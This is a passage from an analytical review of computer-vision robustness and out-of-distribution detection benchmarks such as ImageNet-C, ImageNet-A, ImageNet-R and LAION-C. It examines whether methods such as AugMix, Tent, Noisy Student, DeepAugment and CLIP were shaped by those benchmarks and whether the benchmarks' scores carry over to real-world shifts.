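AugMix started from an existing list of image operations and removed those that overlapped with ImageNet-C's corruptions, including changes of brightness and contrast. It did this to follow the benchmark's rule against training on the test corruptions, even though keeping the operations would probably have improved its score. The benchmark's rules, as well as its score, therefore affected how people trained a network.

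However, the first author of AugMix was Hendrycks, who had also built ImageNet-C. The paper shows that the benchmark could be a useful target, but it gives little evidence of whether the benchmark changed what other groups worked on. Those groups' own methods are better evidence. One of them, Patch Gaussian, adds patches of random noise to training images. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2019) lists Patch Gaussian with an mCE of 60.4%, against 76.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50, although the two results used different image sizes. Gaussian noise is one of the 15 test corruptions, so Patch Gaussian's inventors interpreted the rule less strictly than AugMix's did.

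### Tent and test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation changes a network during use, as new images arrive, whereas AugMix changes it beforehand. Dequan Wang, Evan Shelhamer and three colleagues introduced Tent, a well-known test-time adaptation method, in a paper that Paper Digest ranks 14th at ICLR 2021.

Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale each internal feature so that its values have a standard average and spread:

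$$\text{output} = \gamma \, \frac{h - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta,$$

where $h$ is the feature, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its average and spread, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are numbers that the network learned in training. Normally $\mu$ and $\sigma$ also come from the training images. If every new photograph is foggy, the features may all shift in a similar way, and the old values will no longer fit.

Tent calculates $\mu$ and $\sigma$ afresh from each batch of new images. It then adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to lower the entropy of the network's predictions,

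$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

which is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes and low when it is confident in one. For two classes, the entropy is 0.67 for a 60–40 split and 0.33 for a 90–10 split. Nobody has to label the new images, because the calculation uses only the network's own predictions.

On ImageNet-C, recalculating only the means and spreads gave a ResNet-50 an average error of about 50%. Adjusting $\gamma$ and $\beta$ as well reduced it to 44%, the best published result at the time.

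Tent trains on the corrupted test images, though without their labels. Its score therefore does not show how a network copes with a distortion it has never encountered, which is what Hendrycks and Dietterich's rule was supposed to test. ImageNet-C also helps Tent by keeping each corruption and severity separate. The images in a batch usually have the same kind of damage, so a method can learn a lot about that damage from the batch. An outdoor camera may produce a mixture, but a car driving through fog for an hour does receive many images with similar damage, so the set-up can be realistic.

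Lowering entropy also raises a more basic safety concern, because it makes a network more confident whether its answer is right or wrong. If a classifier of cats and dogs received photographs of airplanes, Tent would push it towards a confident answer of cat or dog. Amodei and colleagues worried about this kind of confident error, which would also undermine detectors like the MSP. A method can therefore improve a network's ImageNet-C score while possibly making its confidence less useful as a warning.

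### Leaderboards and copies of the format

Papers With Code, a former website that collected results from published papers, had leaderboards for ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. A community copy of its archive links the paper by Hendrycks and Dietterich to more than a dozen code implementations, only one of them official. One of the paper's labels in the archive is "adversarial defense", although the paper carefully distinguishes ordinary corruptions from inputs that an attacker designs. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that began with such attacks, later added rankings on corrupted images, which probably encouraged people to treat corruptions and attacks as versions of one problem.

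The detection baseline was harder to put on a leaderboard because the 2016 paper left the choice of datasets open. The OpenOOD project later provided a common set of detection tests.

Leaderboards and code links show that people could easily use a benchmark, so they are slightly better evidence of actual use than citations. Stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site, are weaker evidence because a star may be only a bookmark. The ImageNet-A page on GitHub had 602 stars by March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *natural-adv-examples*.

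Researchers also copied ImageNet-C's format for tasks other than classification. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* tests models that label every pixel against many kinds of image corruption, using almost 400,000 images from three datasets, including street scenes. Unlike in the results for classifiers, better models were in most cases also more robust to corruption. In 2026, RobustSpring applied the format to models that estimate movement and depth from video frames or pairs of cameras, as listed on ML Anthology's *Agnihotri, Shashank*. VLM-RobustBench applied it to models that answer questions about images.

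These copies suggest that the idea of a fixed set of corruptions spread further than the original dataset. Building a new benchmark takes more commitment than citing one, and the builder has usually decided that the problem matters and the format works. But such benchmarks mainly produce more measurements and may never change how anyone trains a model.

### Noisy Student

The most striking early scores on these tests came from Google. Xie and colleagues wanted to improve ImageNet accuracy by using photographs that nobody had labelled. Their method, Noisy Student, has these steps:

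1. Train a network, the "teacher", on labelled ImageNet photographs.
2. Use the teacher to label a large collection of other photographs.
3. Train a second network, the "student", on both sets. The student is at least as large as the teacher, and its training includes distortions of the images and random changes to the network.
4. Make the student the new teacher and repeat.

The teacher labels clean photographs, and the student is trained to give distorted copies the same labels. This teaches the student, for example, that a photograph and a slightly shifted copy show the same thing. The distortions and random changes are the "noise" in the method's name.

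The unlabelled photographs came from a Google collection of about 300 million. Xie and colleagues trained networks in three rounds, and the largest network took six days on 2,048 processor cores.

They then took the network with the best ImageNet accuracy and ran it on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-A accuracy | ImageNet-C mCE | ImageNet-P mean flip rate |
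|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier best results | 86.4% | 61.0% | 45.7% | 27.8% |
| Same network without Noisy Student | 85.5% | 49.6% | 42.5% | 23.7% |
| Noisy Student | 88.4% | 83.7% | 28.3% | 12.2% |

Lower is better in the last two columns. The top row combines results from two closely related networks trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. The comparison with Noisy Student on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P is not quite fair, because those two networks used smaller versions of the images. At the same size, Noisy Student scored 30.0% and 14.2%, still far ahead.

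The middle row is a cleaner comparison because it covers the same network design with and without the new training. ImageNet accuracy rose by 2.9 points and ImageNet-A accuracy by 34.1. Much of the ImageNet-A gain probably comes from how Hendrycks and colleagues selected the photographs. Taori and colleagues measured a rise of at least eight points on ImageNet-A for each point of ordinary accuracy. At that rate, the 2.9-point gain alone would have raised ImageNet-A accuracy by at least 23 points.

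The ImageNet-C result is harder to dismiss, because nobody selected those images for being difficult for a particular network. Noisy Student reduced the network's errors on ordinary photographs by a fifth, but its mCE by a third. Two likely reasons are training with distortions and using a much larger collection of photographs.

The paper gives little sign that the benchmarks affected how Google built the network. Xie and colleagues called the gains on the robustness tests "surprising", which suggests they had not been aiming for them. They also distorted their training images with RandAugment, a standard set of operations that includes changes of brightness and contrast. Those two are also ImageNet-C corruptions, and AugMix had excluded them for that reason. A team designing a network for ImageNet-C would at least have had to discuss the overlap.

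The benchmarks changed how Xie and colleagues presented their work. The abstract reports all three robustness scores next to ImageNet accuracy. Within months of ImageNet-A's release, a leading laboratory thought a good score on it was worth advertising. This could affect what other laboratories build if they start to compete on the same scores, but it is not evidence that any did.

Noisy Student also uses the detection idea, to clean its training data. The Google collection included many photographs of things outside ImageNet's classes. Xie and colleagues had a smaller network classify every photograph and discarded those whose top class got a probability of 0.3 or less, since such images are usually "out-of-domain". This is the maximum softmax probability with a threshold. They compared the step to two earlier papers on learning from unlabelled data, so they may not have got it from the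 2016 baseline. The idea is simple enough for several groups to have arrived at it separately, and searching for citations of the baseline would miss many uses of this kind.

### DINOv3 and the studies of 2026

Six years later, *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) again reported results on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C. DINOv3 is a family of vision models from Meta, the largest with 7 billion parameters. The models learn from images without labels or captions, and engineers then use them as a base for many tasks. For a benchmark like ImageNet-C, a researcher can leave the model unchanged, train a simple classifier on its output for ordinary photographs, and test that classifier on corrupted ones.

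Siméoni and colleagues stated three aims: a model that would work across many tasks and areas, better "dense features", and a range of model sizes for other people to use. Dense features describe each small region of an image instead of the whole, which helps with tasks such as outlining objects and estimating depth. Siméoni and colleagues also mentioned robustness to distribution shift, but as a welcome property of models that learn without labels, not as one of their aims.

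According to the report, the team made its main technical change because dense features gradually got worse in long training runs with large models. The team could see this by mapping which regions of an image the model treated as similar. They introduced a training method called Gram anchoring to prevent it, and connected the method to tasks that depend on dense features. They gave the robustness tests no comparable role in setting out their plans.

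Ordinary ImageNet did affect training directly, because Siméoni and colleagues mixed some of its images into their much larger collection of unlabelled ones. Comparable evidence for ImageNet-C or ImageNet-R would be a decision about data or training that the developers themselves connect to the benchmark. The ODIN and AugMix papers report such decisions. The papers on Noisy Student and DINOv3, which were much closer to the models companies use, report benchmark scores but no stated decision of this kind.

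Companies do not publish all their reasons. A team may drop a version of a model because it scored badly on a robustness test and never mention it. But the same could have happened with dozens of other tests, and a robustness score in a final report is not evidence that the score affected such a decision.

Once a prominent team reports a test, other researchers may adopt it to make their results comparable. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) did this with the corrupted version of CIFAR-10 in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, and said they were following DINOv3's procedure. They wanted to know which part of a vision model gives the most useful description of an image. Engineers normally use the output of the last layer. They trained simple classifiers on many layers of 15 models, then tested them on images with five kinds of corruption at three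 severities. As the corruption got worse, the best results came from earlier layers, and choosing the right place in the network brought larger gains.

This is a constructive use of a corruption benchmark because the result can inform how engineers use a model when images may be damaged, although it does not affect how the model was trained. The study also shows that the tests can still be used to find weaknesses in recent models. With the standard last layer, a medium-sized DINOv3 model scored 98.8% on CIFAR-10 but 87.5% with motion blur and 88.4% with speckle noise.

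In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP and Meta's DINOv2 on nine types of image corruption, all found in ImageNet-C. They did not use ImageNet-C's score, the mean corruption error (mCE), because it requires a classifier and correct labels, whereas these models turn an image into a list of numbers that other software can use for many purposes. Instead, they measured how much that list changes when the image is corrupted. One of their measures is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the lists for all the corrupted versions of an image, so a smaller radius means a more stable model.

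Liu and colleagues found that the models were generally not robust. Blurring images as if through frosted glass lowered the accuracy of one ImageNet classifier by 9.4%. Their new measure also predicted how much accuracy would fall, and they proposed further training to make a model's output more stable. As with ODIN, the method and the measure appeared together, but the method now targeted their own measure instead of ImageNet-C's.

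They also described the robustness of such models to ordinary image damage as "largely unexplored", although ImageNet-C had come out seven years earlier and had thousands of citations. That seems too strong, because Siméoni and colleagues had reported ImageNet-C results for this type of model a year earlier. But it fits how companies had used the test, which was to add one more result to their reports on finished models.

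## Experiments on whether robustness scores carry over to other conditions

Improving a model's accuracy on images with software-generated fog makes it safer only if its accuracy also improves in conditions that occur in use, such as real fog, a new camera or an unfamiliar street. From 2019 on, several groups tested whether gains on ImageNet-C and similar benchmarks carry over to such conditions. They disagreed at first, partly because they tested different kinds of shift. Models trained on web-scale data then raised a new problem, because nobody could be sure that the test images were still unfamiliar to them.

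### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues started from the problem that a model can have higher raw accuracy on shifted data just because it is a better classifier in general. Suppose one model scores 80% on ordinary photographs and 75% on shifted ones, while a second scores 90% and 76%. The second model loses 14 points under the shift and the first loses only 5, so the second's one-point lead on shifted photographs may come entirely from its better general accuracy.

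They therefore compared each model with what its ordinary accuracy would predict. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on ordinary images, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on shifted images, and $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy one would expect from a standard model with ordinary accuracy $x$. To estimate $\beta$, they fitted a line to models that had trained only on ImageNet and without any special robustness method.

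The line that Recht and colleagues fitted for their rebuilt ImageNet test set can serve as a rough $\beta$. It predicts 68.6% accuracy on the rebuilt set for a model with 80% on the original, and 79.7% for a model with 90%. If the two invented models had been tested on that shift, the first would have an effective robustness of 75 − 68.6 = 6.4 points and the second 76 − 79.7 = −3.7 points.

Taori and colleagues fitted their own lines after replacing each accuracy $p$ with $\log(p/(1-p))$, because this gave the best fit. The transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so an increase from 90% to 95% becomes a difference of 0.75, while an increase from 50% to 55% becomes only 0.20.

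A method can raise effective robustness and still be useless if it lowers accuracy on ordinary images a lot and on shifted images a little less. Taori and colleagues therefore also measured relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted images that a method produces. For example, on a test with neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models, which are trained on images altered to fool them, had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But among ResNet-50 networks, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by an average of 8.5 points.

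### What 204 models did on unmodified photographs

Of the 204 models, 78 were standard ImageNet models, 86 used a method meant to make them robust, and a few dozen had trained on much more data. Taori and colleagues called a shift "synthetic" if someone had altered the images to test robustness, as in ImageNet-C, and "natural" if the images were unmodified. Their natural shifts included the rebuilt test set (ImageNetV2), ImageNet-A, several sets of video frames, and ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and in unusual positions.

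For standard models, ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on most of these sets very well. The fit was almost perfect on ImageNetV2, and ordinary accuracy explained 95% of the variation on ObjectNet. Most robustness methods left a model on or near the line fitted to the standard models.

Taori and colleagues then checked whether models with high effective robustness on synthetic corruptions also had it on natural shifts. They left out the standard models, which lie near the line by construction. These are the correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one:

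| Natural shift | Correlation with robustness to corruptions |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 |
| Single video frames (two sets) | 0.60 and 0.50 |
| Worst frame among neighbouring video frames (two sets) | 0.65 and 0.52 |

They concluded that synthetic robustness is at most weakly related to natural robustness. That fits the first three rows but understates the moderate relation in the video results. This may be because video frames often contain blur and compression damage, which ImageNet-C simulates.

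Training on a corruption does not necessarily improve robustness to another shift, even when robustness to the two is fairly highly correlated. Robustness to brightness changes had a correlation of up to 0.56 with robustness on ImageNetV2, yet models trained on brightness changes gained no substantial effective robustness there. The model that had learned to handle altered colour saturation still lost 18% of its accuracy on neighbouring video frames, compared with 19% for an ordinary model.

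More diverse training data was the main exception, though the gains were small. On ImageNetV2, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures reached 1.5. Google's Noisy Student, which used 300 million extra images, reached 1.1 points, meaning that its accuracy fell by 7.5 points rather than the 8.6 predicted by the line.

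The number of images alone did not explain even these gains. Another network trained on the same Google collection had an effective robustness of −0.2. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness stayed about the same. They suspected that the variety or quality of the labels mattered, but could not identify which property of the larger datasets had helped.

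### DeepAugment and the reply

An early version of these results appeared in 2019. In "The Many Faces of Robustness", Hendrycks and colleagues disputed the sharp line between synthetic and natural shifts. They built ImageNet-R and three other sets of real images to test it, and introduced a new way of altering training images, DeepAugment:

1. Take a network that turns one image into another, such as one that compresses and reconstructs photographs.
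2. Damage the network at random while it processes a photograph, for instance by setting some of its internal numbers to zero or reversing their signs.
3. Keep the result, which usually has strange colours and textures but still shows the same object.
4. Train the classifier on the distorted pictures together with the originals.

Which network produces the distortions matters little. An untrained network with random weights worked about as well as the two trained ones that Hendrycks and colleagues used.

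They compared DeepAugment with AugMix, which blends simple distortions of each training photograph, and with other methods. All the results below are for a ResNet-50, and lower is better in every column:

| Training | Error on ordinary photographs | Error on ImageNet-R | mCE on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9% | 63.9% | 76.7% |
| With 10 times more labelled data | 7.0% | 62.8% | 65.8% |
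| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% | 68.3% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 65.3% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 60.4% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | 53.6% |

The first column covers the same 200 classes as ImageNet-R. Combining the two methods cut the error on renditions by more than ten points but barely changed the error on ordinary photographs, so the gain did not come from better classification in general. The renditions are real paintings, toys and tattoos, so this is a clear case of synthetic training helping with a natural shift. Extra labelled data, which had done best in the earlier comparison, hardly helped.

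The abstract also says that the new method beat models trained on 1,000 times more labelled data. That is true on ImageNet-C, where a larger network reached an mCE of 44.5% with the two methods and 51.7% with a billion Instagram pictures. On ImageNet-R, training on the Instagram pictures gave a much lower error, 24.2% against 47.9%, though those pictures probably included many renditions.

Hendrycks and colleagues attributed the gains to less reliance on texture. Standard networks rely heavily on surface patterns such as fur, which a cartoon dog lacks. Distorting the textures of the training images pushes a network to use other features, such as shape. If this is right, the same training should help with other changes in texture or fine detail but do little for other kinds of change.

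Their remaining tests fit this prediction. Real Blurry Images contains 1,000 photographs that they found on Flickr by searching for ImageNet classes together with the word "blurry". Every method that helped with ImageNet-C also helped here, and the networks ranked nearly the same as on synthetic blur. But the gains were smaller. DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered the error from 65% to 45% on synthetic blur and from 58.7% to 51.7% on real blur, a drop about a third as large in percentage points.

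Another test used pictures of shopfronts from Google StreetView, which the network had to sort into 20 types of business, such as bakeries and pharmacies. The training pictures were taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019 with a new camera system. Testing on pictures from an older camera or an earlier year raised a ResNet-50's error from 27.2% to at most 28.6%, while pictures from France raised it to 56.7%. AugMix reduced the error on French pictures to 55.4%, but DeepAugment increased it to 59.1%. French shops differ in architecture and storefront design, and training on distorted textures does not prepare a network for those differences.

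Hendrycks and colleagues could keep each version of the StreetView data for only 30 days, so they tested only methods that alter the training images. Larger models or more data might have done better on the images from France. They tried both on a fourth set, which showed clothes partly hidden or photographed from new angles and distances, but nothing they tried helped much beyond what ordinary accuracy would predict.

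### What is left of the disagreement

Taori and colleagues later tested the DeepAugment models and confirmed that DeepAugment with AugMix had substantial effective robustness on renditions (10.2 points for a ResNet-50). They also found that DeepAugment had no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. By then the two groups largely agreed on the facts.

Across all the non-standard models, robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.35 with robustness on ImageNet-R. Among models with robustness methods other than adversarial training, the correlation was 0.76. A good ImageNet-C score was therefore some indication of robustness to renditions, at least for methods like AugMix.

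The claim that robustness methods offer little on natural shifts therefore no longer holds for renditions and blur. It still holds for new collections of ordinary photographs, unusual poses and foreign shopfronts, and these seem at least as common in practice as cartoons. Hendrycks and colleagues overstated the opposite case when they called ImageNet-C "a controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness", because they had compared its blurs with real ones but not its snow, fog or noise. Their shopfront results also include a large real-world failure that methods developed for ImageNet-C did not fix.

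Another reason for caution about the training methods is a 2021 finding by Mintun and colleagues, cited in *LAION-C*, that such methods do well on ImageNet-C because their distortions resemble its corruptions. AugMix and DeepAugment followed the rule against training on the test corruptions, but a distortion with a different name can still teach a network much the same thing.

Hendrycks and colleagues also concluded that no method helped on every kind of shift and that researchers should test on several shifts at once. That conclusion has held up well, and it means that a single robustness score, however carefully constructed, is a poor basis for deciding whether a model is ready for a new place or use.

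### CLIP

OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, did far better on several of these tests than any method designed to improve robustness on ImageNet. It was trained on 400 million captioned images. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, another does the same for text, and training makes the lists for an image and its caption similar. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with short captions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. Researchers call this "zero-shot" classification because it requires no training on ImageNet's labels.

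Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, averaged results over seven natural shifts. Zero-shot CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift. A comparison of a small CLIP model with a ResNet-50 shows how unusual this was:

| Test | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | Small CLIP model, zero-shot |
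|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 63.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 36.1% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.2% | 31.4% |

CLIP was worse on ordinary ImageNet photographs and much better on both robustness tests. (ImageNet-A exaggerates the difference, because its builders chose the photographs to fool a ResNet-50.)

One possible explanation for CLIP's robustness was that captions teach a network more than class labels do. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* by training some models with captions and others with class labels on the same ImageNet photographs. The caption models were no more robust than the others, and neither kind was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP. This suggests that CLIP's robustness comes from the images it was trained on. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) argues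 that captions do improve robustness, so they may still have some effect.

Another problem is that effective robustness uses ImageNet accuracy to measure ordinary ability. This suits models trained on ImageNet, but ImageNet images differ somewhat from zero-shot CLIP's training data, so CLIP's ImageNet accuracy may understate its general ability and inflate its effective robustness. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) describes an experiment that used a different set of web images, YFCC-15M, as the reference. By that measure, no model in the experiment, including CLIP, was significantly more robust than the others. CLIP does classify more renditions correctly than a ResNet-50, but whether that counts as robustness depends partly on which images are used as the reference.

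### Near-duplicates and artistic style

A web-scale dataset may contain the test images or very similar ones. OpenAI did not release CLIP's training data, so researchers studied versions of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found reason to suspect that CLIP scores higher on test images that resemble its training data. About 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of sketches of ImageNet objects, had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, while only 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. A LAION-trained CLIP model correctly classified 69% of the sketches with near-duplicates in LAION-400M, but only 35% of those with no similar image there.

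Sketches with duplicates in LAION could also just be easier to classify, so they ran an experiment. For each test image, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then removed every LAION picture that was more similar to the test image than that one. This left a collection no closer to the test images than ImageNet is. They then trained CLIP from scratch on this collection plus ImageNet's photographs.

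Removing 5.7 million pictures similar to ImageNet-R from CLIP's training data lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-R only from 72.9% to 69.5%. Removing 8.3 million pictures similar to ImageNet-Sketch lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary images, would have scored about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. Near-duplicates therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

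However, if the test contained a sketch of a dog, this procedure removed similar sketches of dogs but left in sketches of cats, cars and everything else, so CLIP could still learn what sketches look like. Mayilvahanan and colleagues recognised the problem but had no reliable way to find every sketch in such a large collection.

In a follow-up study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers to sort the rest. They set the classifiers strictly enough that about 98% of the images accepted as natural were natural. At least 7.9% of LAION images were renditions, compared with about 0.4% of ImageNet images. Even the earlier study's most heavily reduced collection still contained about 11 million renditions.

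They then trained CLIP on three collections of about 57 million images each and tested the models on cleaned-up versions of the usual test sets:

| Training images | Accuracy on natural photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| The same, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. Strict filtering might also have made the natural collection less varied in other ways, but the second row shows that putting renditions back was enough to restore the score, so it is fairly clear that their absence caused the drop. The drop was about the same for collections from 4 million to 57 million images, so it will probably hold for larger ones, though nobody has trained a model at OpenAI's scale this way.

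ImageNet-R tests whether a network trained on ImageNet can recognise objects in styles it has hardly encountered. For a model trained on the web, it mostly tests how well the model learned from renditions in its training data. This difference matters for safety because Amodei and colleagues were worried about situations that engineers had not foreseen, and training data collected in advance may not cover them. It may not matter to a user who needs a model to recognise cartoons.

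The finding explains only part of CLIP's robustness. On ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and ImageNetV2, which contain natural photographs, the model trained without renditions had about the same effective robustness as models trained on the full mixture. Something else about web photographs, perhaps their variety, must account for the robustness on these three datasets.

### LAION-C

ImageNet-C may have the same problem, since the web is full of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. *LAION-C* gives three kinds of evidence that most of its corruptions are no longer unfamiliar to models trained on web-scale data:

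- Searching LAION for the names of the corruptions easily turned up pictures with similar damage.
- Recent models got similar, fairly high scores on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, but their scores varied widely on the new LAION-C distortions.
- A standard measure of the distance between two sets of images, based on features that a network extracts from them, put ImageNet-C at about 40 from LAION and LAION-C at about 70.

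This evidence makes the case plausible, but it is weaker than the evidence on renditions. High scores could also mean that the models have become better at handling unfamiliar damage. Nobody has run the comparable experiment, which would be to remove the blurred and noisy pictures from a web-scale collection and retrain a model on the rest.

The new benchmark therefore uses six distortions strange enough to be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other small pictures, and another covers it with stickers. The others use bent vertical lines, digital glitches, overlapping geometric shapes, and a checkerboard of light and dark squares. Each distortion has five levels of intensity. The team sorted 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad groups, such as "dog" and "boat", so that people could take the same test.

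The study tested 58 vision models and 19 people on six image distortions. In a total of 11,400 trials, people viewed an image for up to 2.5 seconds in a dark laboratory and then chose one of 16 icons. The best models did about as well as the best people on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, although people beat every model on the most intense vertical lines. On the other three distortions, the best model did much better than the best person.

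This is some of the best evidence that recent models can handle damage they have probably never encountered. One large CLIP-based model scored 88% on the light-and-dark checkerboard and 70% on glitches, but only 25% on stickers. Guessing would score about 6%. Training on the same distortions raised its sticker score to 67%, so enough of the object must have been left in those pictures.

The comparison with people somewhat favors the models. It takes the best of 58 models and the best of 19 people separately for each condition, and the larger group has more chances to produce a high score. The models may also have used clues in the background, and they made different mistakes from the people, so a model that matches human accuracy won't necessarily fail on the same pictures a person would.

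LAION-C will stay useful only while its distortions remain rare in training data. Its makers ask people not to train on it, and Hendrycks and Dietterich made a similar request for ImageNet-C.

### "Safetywashing"

A more general worry is that a safety benchmark may mostly measure how capable a model is, so companies could present any larger model as safer. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. The paper tests ImageNet-A, which Hendrycks helped create. He also supplied the idea for the paper and directed how it framed the results.

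They ranked a set of models by capability, ranked them again by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, and 0% means the rankings are unrelated. They measured capability by combining a dozen tests into one score for language models and by using ImageNet accuracy for vision models. They treated anything below 40% as a low correlation. For comparison, ordinary capability tests for language models had an average correlation of 67.5%.

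About half of the safety benchmarks they studied closely followed capability. These are the results for vision models:

| Test | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 97.9% |
| Images optimised to fool the model | −41.8% |
| Calibration, by Brier score | 98.5% |
| Calibration, by root-mean-square error | 15.2% |

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The two calibration rows show how much the result depends on the formula. The Brier score penalises inaccuracy as well as miscalibration, so accurate models do well on it even if their confidence is unreliable. The other measure depends only on the mismatch between confidence and accuracy.

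By this standard, ImageNet-A scores add almost no information beyond ImageNet accuracy. Ren and colleagues suggest that ImageNet-A may have captured something distinct in earlier models. But their figure for it seems to come from a set of 63 adversarially trained models, and would probably be lower with a wider range of models. The small CLIP model is a clear exception. It scored 63.4% on ImageNet and 31.4% on ImageNet-A, while a ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on ImageNet and only 6.1% on ImageNet-A. So the test can still distinguish between models trained on very different data.

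Of the best-known robustness and detection tests, the main analysis covers only ImageNet-A. It reports no correlations for ImageNet-C or ImageNet-R, and it explicitly excludes anomaly detection. For ImageNet-C, the DeepAugment results suggest that the correlation would depend on which models were compared. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had a much lower mCE than a standard one, but a slightly higher error on ordinary photographs. A comparison dominated by increasingly large models would probably show a much closer link between the two measures.

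Ren and colleagues discuss ImageNet-C as an example of a good rule that people stopped following. Hendrycks and Dietterich had proposed relative mCE, a score that controls for ordinary accuracy, but later researchers gradually moved to scores that track capability more closely. Ren and colleagues cite the CLIP paper by Radford and colleagues as an example. This seems a little unfair, since that paper did report effective robustness, which also controls for ordinary accuracy. Ren and colleagues' larger point is still reasonable. A company that wants a better score will usually find it easier to train a stronger model than to follow a convention for comparing models, so they want the score itself to include the control.

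One could object that a safety property is still real if it improves with capability. If stronger models make fewer mistakes on hard photographs, people who depend on them are better off. Ren and colleagues largely accept this, but they would rather safety researchers spend their time on problems that larger models will not solve by default. That seems right to me as a rule for choosing new projects, but it does not show that the older benchmarks measured nothing useful.

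Two studies from 2026 refine the method. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety tests for AI agents. In one, a model judges whether an agent's actions were unsafe. The test's headline score had a correlation of 0.76 with a standard knowledge test, but the share of harmless cases judged correctly had a correlation of only 0.16 across twenty models. That second correlation had been 0.85 when Wang and colleagues had tested only nine models. A correlation with capability can therefore depend heavily on the scoring formula and on which models are in the sample.

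The other study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), compared 56 benchmarks. Capability tests with the same stated subject tended to rank models in a similar order, but safety tests often did not, and for refusal and bias the correlations were frequently near or below zero. A safety test can therefore be independent of capability and still correlate poorly with other tests of the same thing. The image benchmarks, which are all called robustness tests, have a similar problem. DeepAugment and AugMix together greatly improved a ResNet-50's scores on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, but raised its accuracy on ImageNet-A only from 2.2% to 3.9%.

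## Experiments on whether detection scores measure detection

A detector's score is meaningful only if the test's unfamiliar images really are unfamiliar and differ from the familiar ones in the way the detector should detect. From 2022 on, several groups checked both conditions for the tests that followed the 2016 baseline and found problems with each.

### Known objects among the unfamiliar images

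Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, looked through 400 random images from each of twelve test sets that researchers used as unfamiliar inputs for ImageNet classifiers. Many of the images showed an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes:

| Test set | Images with a known object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
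| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes the categories overlapped. The largest group in Species is fungi, and ImageNet has a mushroom class. In other cases an ImageNet object appeared by accident, such as a plate in a picture of a table knife. Hendrycks and his co-authors had built both Species and ImageNet-O to be more careful tests than earlier ones.

Good classifiers lose points on these images. One test photograph shows a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer confidently recognised the oranges, which are an ImageNet class, and the test counted its high confidence as a missed anomaly. A weaker ResNet-50 guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which the test counted as a correct detection.

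Bitterwolf and colleagues then built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), a set of 5,879 individually checked images in 64 classes, 35 of them taken from Species. They ran eleven detectors on many networks, and many of the detectors could not consistently beat the maximum softmax probability (MSP). They also made simple artificial images like those a faulty camera might produce. Surprisingly many detectors missed these, including some that did well on natural photographs.

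### New objects or a new style

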